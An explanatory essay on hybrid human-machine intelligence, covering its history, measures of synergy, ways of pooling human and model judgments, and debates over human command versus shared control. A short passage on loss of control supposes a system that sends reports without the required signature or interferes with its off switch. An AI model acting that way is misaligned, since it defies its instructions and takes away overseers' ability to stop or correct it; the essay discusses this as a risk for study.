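# Hybrid human-machine intelligence: combining human and machine thinking, and whether humans keep control

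## What it means to combine human and machine intelligence

Hybrid intelligence is a system in which people and machines jointly produce a judgment, plan or product, using machines that can learn or reason. For example, a radiologist examines a chest scan for signs of a tumour, while a diagnostic model (a program trained on many earlier scans with known outcomes) calculates the probability that one is present. The radiologist considers both the image and the probability, then writes the report. The arrangement would not count as hybrid if the computer only displayed the image or if the program sent its result straight to the patient, because the judgment would then come from the radiologist alone or the program alone.

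Computer scientists also use "hybrid" for software that combines several AI techniques, such as a neural network, which learns patterns from examples, and logical rules that a programmer writes. That is a different subject, because no person takes part in the software's decisions.

Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021), in *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*, point out that AI researchers apply the term hybrid intelligence to two kinds of system. The first keeps a human in the loop, so the system cannot complete its decision without some human input or approval. For instance, a person steps in when the program's confidence in its output is low, and the correction also helps to improve the program. The second kind has no person in it, only a model of human thinking, such as intuitive reasoning or causal knowledge, that programmers build into the software. Xu and colleagues do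 not accept this second kind as true human-machine hybrid intelligence, because no human operator holds the central role in its decisions. Excluding it seems right, but their reason requires more than the definition does, since a person can take part in a decision without having the last word. People in this field disagree about whether the human should have the last word.

*Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2020) places hybrid systems along a line according to which partner contributes more and how tightly the two depend on each other. People supply nearly all the intelligence at one end and the machine nearly all of it at the other, with the tightest coupling in the middle. A software agent and a user who arrange appointments together are loosely coupled. The radiologist and the diagnostic model are too, since either could produce an answer without the other.

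### Augmentation and synergy

A machine can "help" a person in two senses, which are often confused. Augmentation means that the human with the machine does better than the human alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that the two together do better than either alone. Suppose a radiologist judges 80 of 100 scans correctly without a model and 85 with it. This is augmentation, but if the model alone judges 88 correctly, the pair would need at least 89 for synergy. If H is the human's score, M the machine's and T the score of the two together, augmentation is T > H and synergy is T > max(H, M).

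In the example, the radiologist scores 80 alone and 85 with the model, but the model alone scores 88. The model has augmented the radiologist, yet a hospital that cared only about accuracy would do better to use the model alone. Researchers can discover this only if they test the model by itself, as well as comparing radiologists with and without it. Synergy also requires that the two make different mistakes. Suppose the radiologist would have caught 5 of the 12 scans that the model gets wrong. The pair could then reach 93, but only if the radiologist overrules the model on those 5 and accepts all its correct answers.

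### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) argued that looking for a genius to solve society's problems would not achieve much, because few people score above 150 on IQ tests and none above 200. Ashby wrote that the Romans faced the same limit with muscle power, which was overcome by steam power and could not have been overcome by breeding stronger slaves. A modern workman may have a thousand horsepower at his disposal, although his own muscles supply only about a tenth of one. Amplifying intelligence by the same ratio, 10,000 to 1, would give a person of average intelligence an IQ of a million.

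To make this more than a figure of speech, Ashby needed a definition of intelligence that someone could build. He treated solving a problem as selecting the right answer from a set of possibilities. Generating possibilities is easy, since a random process will eventually produce every answer. A child doodling symbols may write a true equation, but to become a mathematician the child must stop writing false ones. Ashby argued that selection can happen in two stages, in reply to the objection that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select and so can do no more than the designer. In his example, a man hesitates between two plumbers and decides to telephone one of them, which is one bit of selection. This sets off a much larger selection, because his secretary then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 others, which amounts to about 15.6 bits (2 to the power of 15.6 is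 roughly 50,000).

Ashby applied the same scheme to the economy. People would name the conditions they wanted, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and an income of more than £500 a year for every family, and a machine would reject one state of affairs after another until those conditions held. He conceded that building such a machine would be a formidable task and claimed only that the principle was sound. The scheme amplifies human intelligence but is hardly a partnership, because people only set the conditions, and the outcome then depends on whether they named the right ones.

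The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted people and computers to work on the same problem at the same time, which the computers of his day did not allow. He imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and receives a 20-foot sheet of numbers next week, long after the battle is over. The title of his paper, *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), uses a term from biology for two unlike organisms that live in close union and depend on each other, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it.

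Licklider's evidence that thinkers needed a computer as a partner came from a record he kept of his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant how to plot them. Once, he had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours on calculations to make the data comparable. He then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He was also somewhat embarrassed to notice that he chose his problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

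This is thin evidence, as Licklider knew. He was both the observer and the only subject, he called the sampling inadequate, and he hoped that he was not typical. The 85 per cent is better taken as an illustration of where a computer might help than as a measurement of scientific work. But it led him to a definite division of labour. People would set the goals, formulate hypotheses, define the criteria and judge the results, and they would also deal with the very improbable situations for which no program existed. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and plot the graphs. It would do some diagnosis and pattern-matching as well, though Licklider gave it a clearly secondary place there. (The diagnostic model in the hospital does just the work that he expected people to keep.)

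Licklider did not think the partnership would last for ever. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, although he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. Six decades later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, reads him as holding that augmentation may be a passing phase on the way to full automation, but one long enough to deserve thought.

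Engelbart (1962), an engineer at the research institute SRI in California, defined augmenting human intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he described an architect working at a screen three feet wide, with a computer as "clerk". The architect makes every design choice and enters the floors and walls. The computer redraws the building, shows it from the road and calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto passing drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

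Engelbart and his colleagues also tried the reverse of augmentation by fastening a pencil to a brick and writing with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and had to make the letters larger when they hurried. If people had never had a handier writing tool, he argued, they would have kept fewer records and attempted fewer long calculations, and their concepts would have developed differently. A computer might change thinking as much in the other direction. The experiment shows that a bad tool slows writing, but the effect on thought is a conjecture, and Engelbart claimed only a little intuitive support for it.

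His view of where the added intelligence resides lasted longer. He thought it belonged to the whole system, by which he meant a human together with the language, artefacts and methods in which that human is trained. He did not expect to raise anyone's native intelligence. He called the source of the added intelligence "synergism", a total effect greater than the sum of the separate effects. Researchers who speak of synergy today use a slightly different test. They compare the pair with its better member, because adding the two scores makes no sense when, for example, one member reads 80 of 100 scans correctly and the other reads 88.

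### The return of the idea

The idea returned as "hybrid intelligence" in the second half of the 2010s, when machine learning had made computers good at tasks that Licklider left to people. Kamar's *Directions in Hybrid Intelligence* (2016) is about complementing AI systems with human intelligence, which reverses Engelbart's arrangement because people make up for what the machine lacks. Zheng and colleagues followed with *Hybrid-Augmented Intelligence* (2017), and Dellermann and colleagues with *Hybrid Intelligence* (2019), published in a journal of business informatics. The term was also in commercial use by 2018, when a company website cited in *The future of human-AI collaboration* (2021), a taxonomy of design knowledge for such systems, offered "hybrid intelligence" for managing financial assets. Akata and colleagues set out *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (2020). In their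 subtitle, they take up Engelbart's phrase about augmenting human intellect and call for AI that is collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable.

### How four issues came to hang together

In a review for specialists in human-computer interaction, Xu and colleagues found about 890 papers from the preceding ten years and sorted the problems in them into seven groups. Four issues in the review depend on one another, although Xu and colleagues discuss them in separate places rather than as a single argument.

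Following Zheng and colleagues, Xu and colleagues argue that machines, however intelligent, cannot completely replace human intelligence, because they lack intuition, consciousness, reasoning and abstract thinking. They say this is why developing AI in isolation has run into difficulties. If people have these abilities, and machines are faster and handle more data, it makes sense to combine them. Xu and colleagues also cite early work in which the combination achieved results that neither could achieve alone.

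When a human and a machine share a task, someone has to decide which part each does. Human factors researchers, who study people working with machines, call this function allocation. Designers have usually set a fixed division in advance (static allocation), sometimes using the Fitts list, a 1951 inventory of what people and machines each do better. Xu and colleagues recommend dynamic allocation, in which the division changes during operation, because a machine that learns will gain new abilities over time.

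A shifting division between human and machine raises the question of who is in charge at any given moment. Xu and colleagues, writing partly with aviation in mind, argue that the human must always be the ultimate decision maker. An autopilot moves the pilot from flying to supervising, and a supervisor may lose track of the situation and respond slowly or wrongly when taking over. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem.

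Xu and colleagues support the claim about the limits of machines by citing earlier authors, not by measurement, and their literature search ended in May 2021. If machines came to match people at reasoning, much of the case for combining the two would weaken. The demand for human control would remain, because it also rests on accountability. Xu and colleagues want autonomous weapons and vehicles to be under meaningful human control, meaning that the system responds to relevant human reasons and that investigators can trace its acts to a person who understands them. But they set this as a goal for designers and do not prove that designers can reach it.

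### Three meanings of "loss of control"

Loss of control means that people can no longer effectively direct, correct or stop a system. Writers use the phrase for three quite different events.

The most familiar way for a person to lose control of a machine is to take over too late. A car steers itself for an hour, an alarm sounds, and the driver has a few seconds to work out what is wrong. The driver may intervene but lacks the time and awareness to do it well. Xu and colleagues mostly mean this when they write about loss of control and call for effective handover in emergencies.

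Gradual delegation can give a machine control without anyone deciding to hand it over. A hospital might let its model clear the obviously healthy scans, then the doubtful ones, and eventually stop training radiologists. Each step saves money, but after some years no one on the staff can tell whether the model is right. Licklider had already seen something similar in systems whose designers aimed at full automation and fell short. The operators did whatever had proved infeasible to automate, and he suggested that such systems might be called "humanly extended machines".

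Finally, a system may act against its instructions. A program instructed to hold every report for a doctor's signature might send the reports unsigned, or interfere with its off switch. Xu and colleagues warn about unexpected machine behaviour, which is a broader category because it can include a surprising misdiagnosis that breaks no instruction.

A remedy for one of these events may be useless against another. For example, a clearer alarm helps the driver but not a hospital without radiologists. An off switch protects people only if the system does not interfere with it.

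### Where the views part

Writers who accept the same definition of hybrid intelligence still disagree about who should decide and how closely human and machine should be connected. Advocates of human command want a person to make or approve every important decision, much as Engelbart's architect does. Advocates of shared control would let authority move between human and machine as the situation changes. Others hope to couple mind and machine more closely, eventually through brain interfaces, which pass signals directly between the brain and a computer. Some expect machines to take control whatever arrangement people choose. These writers disagree on four questions: whether machines can emulate advanced human cognition, whether a human and machine together outperform the better of the two alone, whether people can divide the work between them permanently, and whether a supervising human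 can still notice and correct errors. The case for human command looks strongest if supervisors do catch errors and much weaker if they do not, even where machines remain far from human reasoning. The case for shared control is stronger if the best division of work keeps changing. If machines can do all the thinking and people add only mistakes, the remaining reasons to keep a human involved are accountability and the wish to stay in charge.

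## The case that human and machine together can outperform either

Researchers who expect lasting gains from combining people and machines argue that the two know different things, make mistakes on different cases, and can learn from each other. A radiologist may know that a patient spent years working with asbestos, which the scan does not show, while the model was trained on more scans than anyone could read in a lifetime. If the two also misread different scans, one can correct the other, and if both learn from the corrections, the pair should keep improving.

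The case for combination depends on synergy, in which the pair outperforms both the person and the machine working alone. Augmentation requires only that the pair outperform the person, which is easy when the machine is the better of the two. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023), a review of research on AI advice, notes that the machine was better in many experiments, so participants could have improved simply by accepting all its advice.

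*Hybrid Intelligence* (Dellermann, Leimeister and colleagues, 2019) makes synergy the aim. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata and colleagues, 2020) defines hybrid intelligence by goals "that were unreachable by either humans or machines". Under this definition, a radiologist and a model that did worse together than the model alone would not count as hybrid intelligence, so no experiment could show that hybrid intelligence fails. It is more useful to read the phrase as a prediction that some partnerships will outperform either partner alone, which may turn out to be false.

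There are four main ways to combine human and machine thinking. The machine can pass difficult cases to a person, the two can judge separately and pool their judgments, they can work in dialogue, or programmers can build a model of human thinking into the machine.

### Passing difficult cases to a person

In the usual human-in-the-loop arrangement, the program handles the cases where its confidence is high, a person handles the rest, and the person's answers help train the program's next version.

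Suppose the diagnostic model that reads 88 of 100 scans correctly has high confidence on 80 of them, of which it gets 76 right, and low confidence on the other 20, of which it gets 12 right. The radiologist, who reads 80 of the 100 correctly, gets 15 of those 20 right. A hospital that uses the model's answers on the high-confidence scans and the radiologist's on the rest gets 91 right. This is synergy, although the radiologist is less accurate overall and reads only a fifth of the scans. But it works only if low confidence is a good guide to error, because the radiologist never sees the 4 scans that the model misreads with high confidence.

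*Directions in Hybrid Intelligence* (Kamar, 2016) describes a more flexible version, in which the program decides case by case whether to request human help. To do this, it needs an estimate of its own accuracy and a model of its helpers' abilities, availability and cost. Kamar and co-workers tried this on Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify images of celestial objects. Their program, CrowdSynth, used 453 features that image-analysis software had extracted from each picture to estimate how accurate the software and each volunteer would be. It then calculated whether the expected value of another vote justified requesting it. This calculation is hard because one vote may not settle a classification even when a long series would, so the program has to plan many votes ahead.

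CrowdSynth matched the highest accuracy of the original project with 47 per cent of its workers. On a fixed budget, its gains were 2.4 times those of assigning workers at random. These results show that the program saved labour, which matters when human attention is scarce, but they do not show that it classified galaxies better than the full crowd had. (Other researchers have since trained programs to learn from data when to hand a case over, which they call learning to defer.)

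Kamar expects the human answers to start a "virtuous improvement cycle". In the hospital, though, 5 of the radiologist's 20 answers are wrong, and the model would learn from those as well. Kamar reports that statistical methods can correct individual workers' mistakes when they are independent, but may fail when a task leads a whole group to err in the same direction. Her team developed models for that case. Even if the cycle succeeds, the gains from combining human and machine may not last, because as the model learns what the radiologist knows about doubtful scans, fewer scans remain doubtful and the radiologist has less to add.

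### Pooling independent judgments

Human and machine can also judge every case separately, with a formula combining the results. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a tumour at 0.7 and the model's estimate is 0.8. If they relied on separate evidence, the combined probability should be higher than either estimate, just as two witnesses who have never met are more convincing than one. Averaging the two would give only 0.75.

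The formula uses odds, which are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Let H be the human's evidence and M the machine's. Bayes' rule, which gives the revised probability of a claim once new evidence comes in, says that

P(yes | H, M) / P(no | H, M) = [P(yes) / P(no)] × [P(H, M | yes) / P(H, M | no)]

Assume that the errors are independent given the truth. This means that, among scans with a tumour, knowing whether the radiologist found it tells us nothing about whether the model did, and likewise among scans without one. The last fraction then splits into a human part, P(H | yes) / P(H | no), and a machine part of the same form. Assume also that "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand. The prior odds are then 1, and the human part equals the odds that the radiologist would give alone, while the machine part equals the model's odds. If p is the human's probability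 of "yes" and q the machine's, it follows that

combined odds = p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q)

A probability of 0.7 gives odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and 0.8 gives odds of 4. Multiplying them gives odds of 9.3, which is a probability of 9.3/10.3, or 0.90. If one partner gives 0.9 for "yes" and the other gives 0.8 for "no", the odds for "yes" are 9 and 0.25. Their product is 2.25, a probability of 0.69, so the combined answer is still the more confident partner's, but with less confidence. The rule assumes that the stated probabilities are accurate, so eight in ten of the scans to which the model assigns 0.8 must show a tumour.

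An uneven prior changes the result a great deal. Suppose only 1 patient in 100 has a tumour, and both partners put the probability for a particular patient at 20 per cent, or odds of 1/4. Multiplying their odds gives 1/16, a probability of about 6 per cent, but this counts the low base rate twice because each partner has already included it. Dividing by the prior odds (1/99) corrects this and gives 86 per cent. Each partner found evidence strong enough to raise the probability from 1 to 20 per cent, and the two pieces of evidence together make a tumour likely.

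The combined probability can thus fall outside the range of the two that went in, which an average never does. Ferrario (2026) shows why this matters in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, which compares a combination with a strict benchmark, the better of the two predictions in every single case, as though someone had picked it with hindsight. A rule that selects one partner's answer can never beat this benchmark, and neither can averaging on yes-or-no questions, under the usual ways of scoring predictions. If the truth is "yes" and the partners said 0.7 and 0.8, no average is closer to the truth than 0.8. Ferrario instead averages the logarithms of the odds and then amplifies the result. Multiplying the odds is one case of this, since it doubles the average of the logarithms. Amplifying enlarges the error whenever both partners lean the wrong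 way. Ordinary synergy is an easier test because it compares totals over all cases, and the hospital with 91 correct readings passed it just by choosing whose answer to use.

Shared errors weaken the gain from pooling. Suppose a rib casts a shadow that looks like a tumour to both the radiologist and the model. Their agreement comes from one misleading feature, but the formula counts it as two pieces of evidence and makes the odds too high. If the model always reproduced the radiologist's judgment, its output would add nothing. Shared errors also leave fewer mistakes that one can correct for the other. In the original example, the radiologist would have caught 5 of the model's 12 errors, so a perfect combination could get only 93 cases right. With independent errors, a radiologist who is right 80 per cent of the time would have caught nine or ten of the 12, and a perfect combination could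 get close to 98 right.

### How different are human and machine errors?

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much the errors of people and machines overlap. They took 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, including bears, boats and ovens, and distorted each one at four levels of noise to make 4,800 images. Each of 145 people classified 200 images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same images and gave a probability for every category. The researchers varied how much they retrained the networks on noisy images, so that some did worse than people and some did better.

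Some images fooled nearly all the networks, but all six people who saw them answered correctly and with high confidence. Other images fooled at least five of the six people but hardly any of the networks.

To combine the answers, Steyvers and colleagues assumed that each partner gives every category a hidden score, which tends to be higher for the true category. A partner's ability depends on how large this difference is relative to the random variation in the scores. The correlation ρ measures how closely the two partners' random variations match, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when they always move together. The model estimates ρ from images whose true category is known and uses it to discount agreement between partners who tend to err together, which the simple odds rule cannot do.

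The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. In their theory, two equally able partners have the ability of one multiplied by √(2/(1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between them. The gain is about 20 per cent with a correlation of 0.4 and about 8 per cent with 0.7. A network that is no better than a second person can therefore be a more useful partner. When one partner is much weaker than the other, however, more correlation can help, because the weaker partner's score reflects their shared noise, which the formula can subtract.

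Their test was also stricter than a test for synergy, because a mixed pair had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. A hospital choosing between a second radiologist and a model would want this comparison. Mixed pairs passed only when the person and the network were similarly accurate. AlexNet, a weak network, was not always a better partner than a second person. If the person's and the network's errors had been independent, mixed pairs would have won across a wider range of accuracy differences, but still not across all of them.

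Including confidence information made the combination more accurate. At the highest noise level, a combination that used only the chosen categories was right 63.6 per cent of the time. Adding the people's confidence ratings raised this to 68.6 per cent, and adding the networks' probabilities as well raised it to 72.2 per cent. Also correcting for the categories that the people and the networks each tended to confuse raised it to 74.8 per cent.

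This is good evidence that people and machines contribute different information, at least about noisy photographs. It doesn't show that people use a machine's advice well, because no participant saw a network's answer and the formula combined the answers. The researchers also made people and networks nearly equal in accuracy by adding noise to the photographs and adjusting the networks' training. In a field where machines are far more accurate than people, the same formula would predict that a person and a machine together do no better than two machines.

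*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) extends the Bayesian model beyond images to combine the judgments of people and large language models. It derives the machine's confidence from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the language model, and again learns the correlation between human and machine from data.

### Working in dialogue

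A conversation between a person and a machine can change their initial judgments, while a formula can only weigh the judgments it receives. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia and the model gives the highest probability to a tumour. The doctor asks which part of the scan produced that result, notices scarring at the top of the lung, remembers where the patient used to live and orders a test for tuberculosis, which was not one of the two initial diagnoses.

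In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) contrast such exchanges with reliance, in which the final answer is always either the human's or the machine's. An exchange allows answers that neither gave at first, but these can also be wrong. That the tuberculosis diagnosis is new is no reason to believe it before the test comes back.

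Kamar approached dialogue from a practical angle. The driver of a semi-autonomous car takes part in the driving all the time, unlike a helper who waits until the program asks. Kamar thought a machine doing such work would have to reason about how to support its human teammate as well as about its own task. Amsterdam Data Science's *The Quest for Hybrid Intelligence* makes the related point that when people collaborate, they keep track of what a colleague knows and what the colleague believes they know. A model that doesn't do this when working with a doctor might explain at length what every doctor learned in medical school and leave out the one thing this doctor missed.

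Some researchers now reserve the word "hybrid" for the closest kind of joint work. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) proposes asking whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgment by independent means. A radiologist who reads a probability off a screen could have, so that partnership is merely complementary. A surgeon with an augmented-reality display operates by means of a digital image of the structures beneath the tissue, and without it could not form a judgment with the same content about where to cut. The test separates two real kinds of dependence, but it doesn't measure the quality of the judgment, since a surgeon may rely completely on a display that is slightly misaligned.

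Dialogue and pooling also interfere with each other. If the radiologist sees the model's 0.8 before looking at the scan, the radiologist's own estimate of 0.7 is no longer independent evidence. Steyvers and colleagues recommend making machine advice as independent of human judgment as possible. A hospital could keep some of the benefit of each by recording the two judgments separately before any discussion.

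### Building human thinking into the machine

Zheng and colleagues (2017) also counted a machine with a built-in model of human cognition as hybrid intelligence. A diagnostic program with a causal model, for example, might recognize a chest drain in the picture as a treatment for a collapsed lung. A program that learned only from correlations could take the drain as a sign of the disease and miss patients who did not have one yet.

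The idea has a long history in cognitive architectures, which are designs for programs that reproduce the main functions of a mind, such as memory, attention and planning. Two well-known examples are Soar and ACT-R. Allen Newell, an early AI researcher, saw these architectures as a way towards a single theory of all cognition.

Xu and colleagues reject the label because such a system has no human operator, but they think the work is important for machine intelligence and want designers to combine it with a human in the loop. In *Cognitive Architecture for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Intelligence*, Krinkin and Shichkina (2022) reviewed existing architectures and found much the same gap, since descriptions of these systems very rarely mention any interaction with humans.

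The objection settles what to call these machines, but not how well they would perform. If programmers succeeded completely, the machine would have the abilities that the person was included to provide. So anyone who supports this work as a form of hybrid intelligence must either expect it to succeed only in part or have a reason other than performance for keeping people involved.

### Co-evolution

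If a machine learns what its human partner knows, the pair's advantage may be temporary. Advocates of co-evolution reply that the person learns too. The survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) describes this as a relationship in which people and AI develop together and both benefit. *The future of human-AI collaboration* gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo, which first learned from human players' moves and later invented moves that taught experienced players new strategies. This example shows that people and machines can learn from each other, but not that a player and the program together would beat the program alone.

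Krinkin, Shichkina and Ignatyev (2021), in *Co-evolutionary hybrid intelligence*, turn the idea into a design. They start from the definition by Akata and colleagues and add two requirements. Human and machine must be able to exchange knowledge and use it correctly, which they call interoperability, and both must develop in the process. Their example is a system that assesses stress from involuntary movements of the limbs:

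1. A device measures the movements, and the AI system plots them and picks out characteristic fragments, including some that a specialist could not have classified.
2. Specialists link those fragments to stages of a neurological disease, periods of treatment and features of the patient's body, and adjust the treatment.
3. The specialists' labels go back into the system for retraining, while the specialists use what they have learned to develop new methods of diagnosis.
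4. The retrained system looks for further features, and the cycle begins again.

The specialists end each cycle with concepts they lacked before, whereas in Kamar's improvement cycle mainly the machine improves. But the example explains the design without testing it, because Krinkin and colleagues give no figures comparing the joint system with the specialists alone or the software alone.

They also argue, more ambitiously, that an AI stronger than human intelligence can only be hybrid. The best proof of such an intelligence, they say, would be a solution to a problem that people could not solve. They reason that human understanding must grow along with the machine's, because someone has to define the problem, want it solved and check the answer. The argument's weakness is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A computer might take weeks to find two large factors of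 a number, but anyone with a calculator can multiply them to check the result. The argument is stronger for problems such as managing an economy, where people may disagree about what counts as a solution and would need to understand a good deal to recognise one.

Proponents say co-evolution has several practical advantages over an ordinary partnership. Either partner may perform a given mental function, so work can pass between them. Krinkin and Shichkina note that a person who is better than the machine at some task in the morning may be worse after hours of tiring work, and they want the system to monitor fatigue and reassign the task. They would also adapt the machine to its particular user, and they hope to capture skills that experts cannot put into words. A professional golfer cannot fully describe a swing, and an experienced radiologist cannot say exactly how they reach a diagnosis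 from an X-ray. A system that watched many such experts over a long period might extract the pattern and teach it to beginners.

This would require closely observing the people involved, possibly including their heart rhythm and brain activity. It would also increase the machine's share in the partnership, and Krinkin and colleagues themselves warn that people could gradually lose control of it.

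### Recent proposals

In *Hybrid Reasoning Systems That Prioritize and Enhance Human Intelligence*, Koon (2025) argues that developers have worked hard on the AI half of the human-machine partnership while human reasoning remains flawed and short-sighted. Koon, a physician, wants tools that strengthen people's critical thinking, ingenuity and expertise. If such tools worked, they would answer the objection that the human contribution shrinks as machines improve, but for now they are only a proposal. A longer journal version replaced the 2025 manuscript in 2026.

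In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for describing how human-AI teams reason, remember, direct their attention and govern themselves. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán welcome it but consider it too general to help designers decide what to build. They also think researchers rely too heavily on complementarity, where the team outperforms both the human and the AI alone, as a measure of success. Citing a 2024 meta-analysis, they note that experimenters still struggle to achieve it. Nobody can know whether a team has achieved it until the correct answers are available, which is too late for a doctor deciding about today's patient. A team can also achieve it and still perform badly. If a radiologist read 50 of 100 scans correctly, a model 55 and the pair 60, the pair would outperform both but still misread 40 scans.

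The three authors therefore suggest treating past synergy as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable, along with its stability when the software changes and the competence of its people. They also want researchers to report the resources each gain requires. If a radiologist and a model together read one more scan in a hundred correctly than the model alone, but only because the radiologist spends ten minutes on every scan, the hospital might do more good by giving that time to patients.

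## Who should decide: human command or shared control

When a radiologist and a diagnostic model disagree about a scan, only one answer can go into the report. A formula can choose the answer, but someone has to decide whether the hospital follows the formula. Under human command, a person makes the final decision, whereas shared control might let a car brake before its driver does or signal the driver to take over.

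### Human command

Xu and colleagues call their version of human command "human-controlled" hybrid intelligence. They want to put the machine in the human's loop, as a "super tool" that supports a person's decisions, whereas engineers usually speak of putting a human in the machine's loop. They would keep a human as the ultimate decision maker even in cars at levels 4 and 5, the top two levels of driving automation, if necessary from a remote control room. SAE, the association of engineers that defines these levels, presumes that nobody needs to monitor the car at either one.

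*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) replaces a single scale of automation with two axes, one for how much the machine does by itself and one for how much a person controls what happens. A well-known single scale from 1978 runs from a human who does everything to a computer that ignores the human. Engineers have often assumed, as this scale does, that every gain in automation takes some control away from people, so people who keep control must give up some of the benefits of automation.

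A mousetrap has little automation and gives its user little control. A piano has no automation and gives the player full control, which players want because they enjoy mastering it. An airbag is highly automated and leaves the driver no control, since nobody could decide in time. A phone camera is highly automated but also gives the user a lot of control. It sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the user sees the picture in advance, chooses the moment and can touch the screen to move the focus from a bush to the person behind it.

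Shneiderman also sketches four designs for a device that relieves pain after surgery. The first is a simple drip that delivers a fixed amount of morphine. The second, more automated, could vary the dose with the time of day and readings from body sensors, but the sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. The third would let patients dose themselves with a trigger, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes between doses and a limit on the total over one to four hours. Shneiderman prefers the fourth, in which the patient squeezes a trigger to ask for more, machine learning sets a suitable dose, and the device explains why it limits the medicine. Staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of these devices and review their records.

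The fourth design refutes the single line, because it has more automation than the drip and also gives the patient more control. But the patient controls only when to ask for a dose. The machine sets the amount and can withhold it. Shneiderman also approves of other machines that block people's actions, such as ignition locks that stop drunk people from starting their cars. He considers both excessive human control and excessive automation dangerous. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a recent restatement of the framework, calls them over-control and over-automation. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers believed that its automatic flight-control system could not fail. They left it out of the manual, and nobody trained the pilots to override it.

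Human command has to mean that people decide in advance what a machine may do alone. They cannot approve every act, because an airbag that waited for approval would be useless. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes setting the machine's independence by risk. AI could handle data entry by itself and moderate online content under human supervision, but with surgical robots or autonomous weapons it should only support a human who makes the final decision. The paper adds that the human's decision must take effect, so if a physician disputes a diagnosis, the system must let the physician change it and then use the corrected version. The airbag doesn't fit this scheme well, because the risk is high and no human has time to decide. Shneiderman's framework handles it better because it considers how quickly the machine must act as well as what is at stake.

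The camera is also an unusually easy case. Its mistakes are visible on the screen, harmless and correctable with one touch, whereas a driver at motorway speed has no preview and cannot undo a crash. Shneiderman hopes that cars will combine high automation with high human control by 2040, but he concedes that researchers still need objective measures of both. Without them, it will be hard to tell whether a car has achieved that combination. He also leaves unsolved how to keep people from losing skills they no longer practise and how to keep them vigilant when they have little to do.

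### Shared control

In *Joint Cognitive Systems*, Hollnagel and Woods (2005) treat a person and a machine as one unit and ask how well that unit controls what it does. On an icy road, for example, the driver's steering and the car's anti-lock brakes together determine whether the car stays in its lane, and it may be pointless to ask which of them was in control. Xu and colleagues recommend this theory as a foundation for hybrid intelligence, although they want the human to have the final say.

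Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, distinguish two ways to divide control within such a unit, trading it and sharing it. A driver who switches on cruise control trades away control of the speed and takes it back by braking. When partners share control, both act at once. Flemisch and colleagues model this on a rider and a horse, who negotiate direction and speed through the reins. The rider can never make the horse fully predictable, so the partnership also depends on training, trust and mutual understanding. They also note that some intelligent partners, such as horses, are more capable of cooperation than others, such as tigers.

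In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) drew on human teamwork to set out what would make a machine a good partner. Team members agree, usually without saying so, to work towards a common goal and to tell the others if they can no longer do their part. They must also be able to predict one another, accept direction, and maintain common ground, the knowledge each can assume the others share. Suppose an autopilot compensates for ice building up on a wing until it no longer can, then disconnects. It flew the plane correctly until then, but it was a bad team member because the pilot learned of the problem when it was almost too late to solve.

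Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned these ideas into a design method in *Coactive Design*. They require partners to be observable, predictable and directable, and each requirement applies in both directions. Consider a car that helps with steering:

- **Observable:** the driver can see whether the car has detected the lane markings, and the car can detect whether the driver is watching the road.
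- **Predictable:** the driver knows that the system may fail on sharp bends, and the system can anticipate how the driver will respond to a warning.
- **Directable:** the driver can correct the steering without switching the system off, and the system can tell the driver to take hold of the wheel.

Shneiderman rejects this approach by name, insisting that computers are not "teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". He thinks designers who imitate human partners will neglect what computers do especially well, such as sensing and displaying large amounts of information. He also thinks a clear division between people and tools makes it easier to see who is responsible. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, take a middle position. They accept AI as a teammate that communicates and adapts, and even allow it to modify operational goals, but they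 reserve the fundamental goals and critical decisions for people. They also warn that calling AI a "teammate" risks a loss of control.

Shneiderman's camera is observable, predictable and directable by its user, so these requirements suit a tool as well as a teammate. The dispute over which word to use therefore matters less than the disagreement over whether the machine should ever direct the person.

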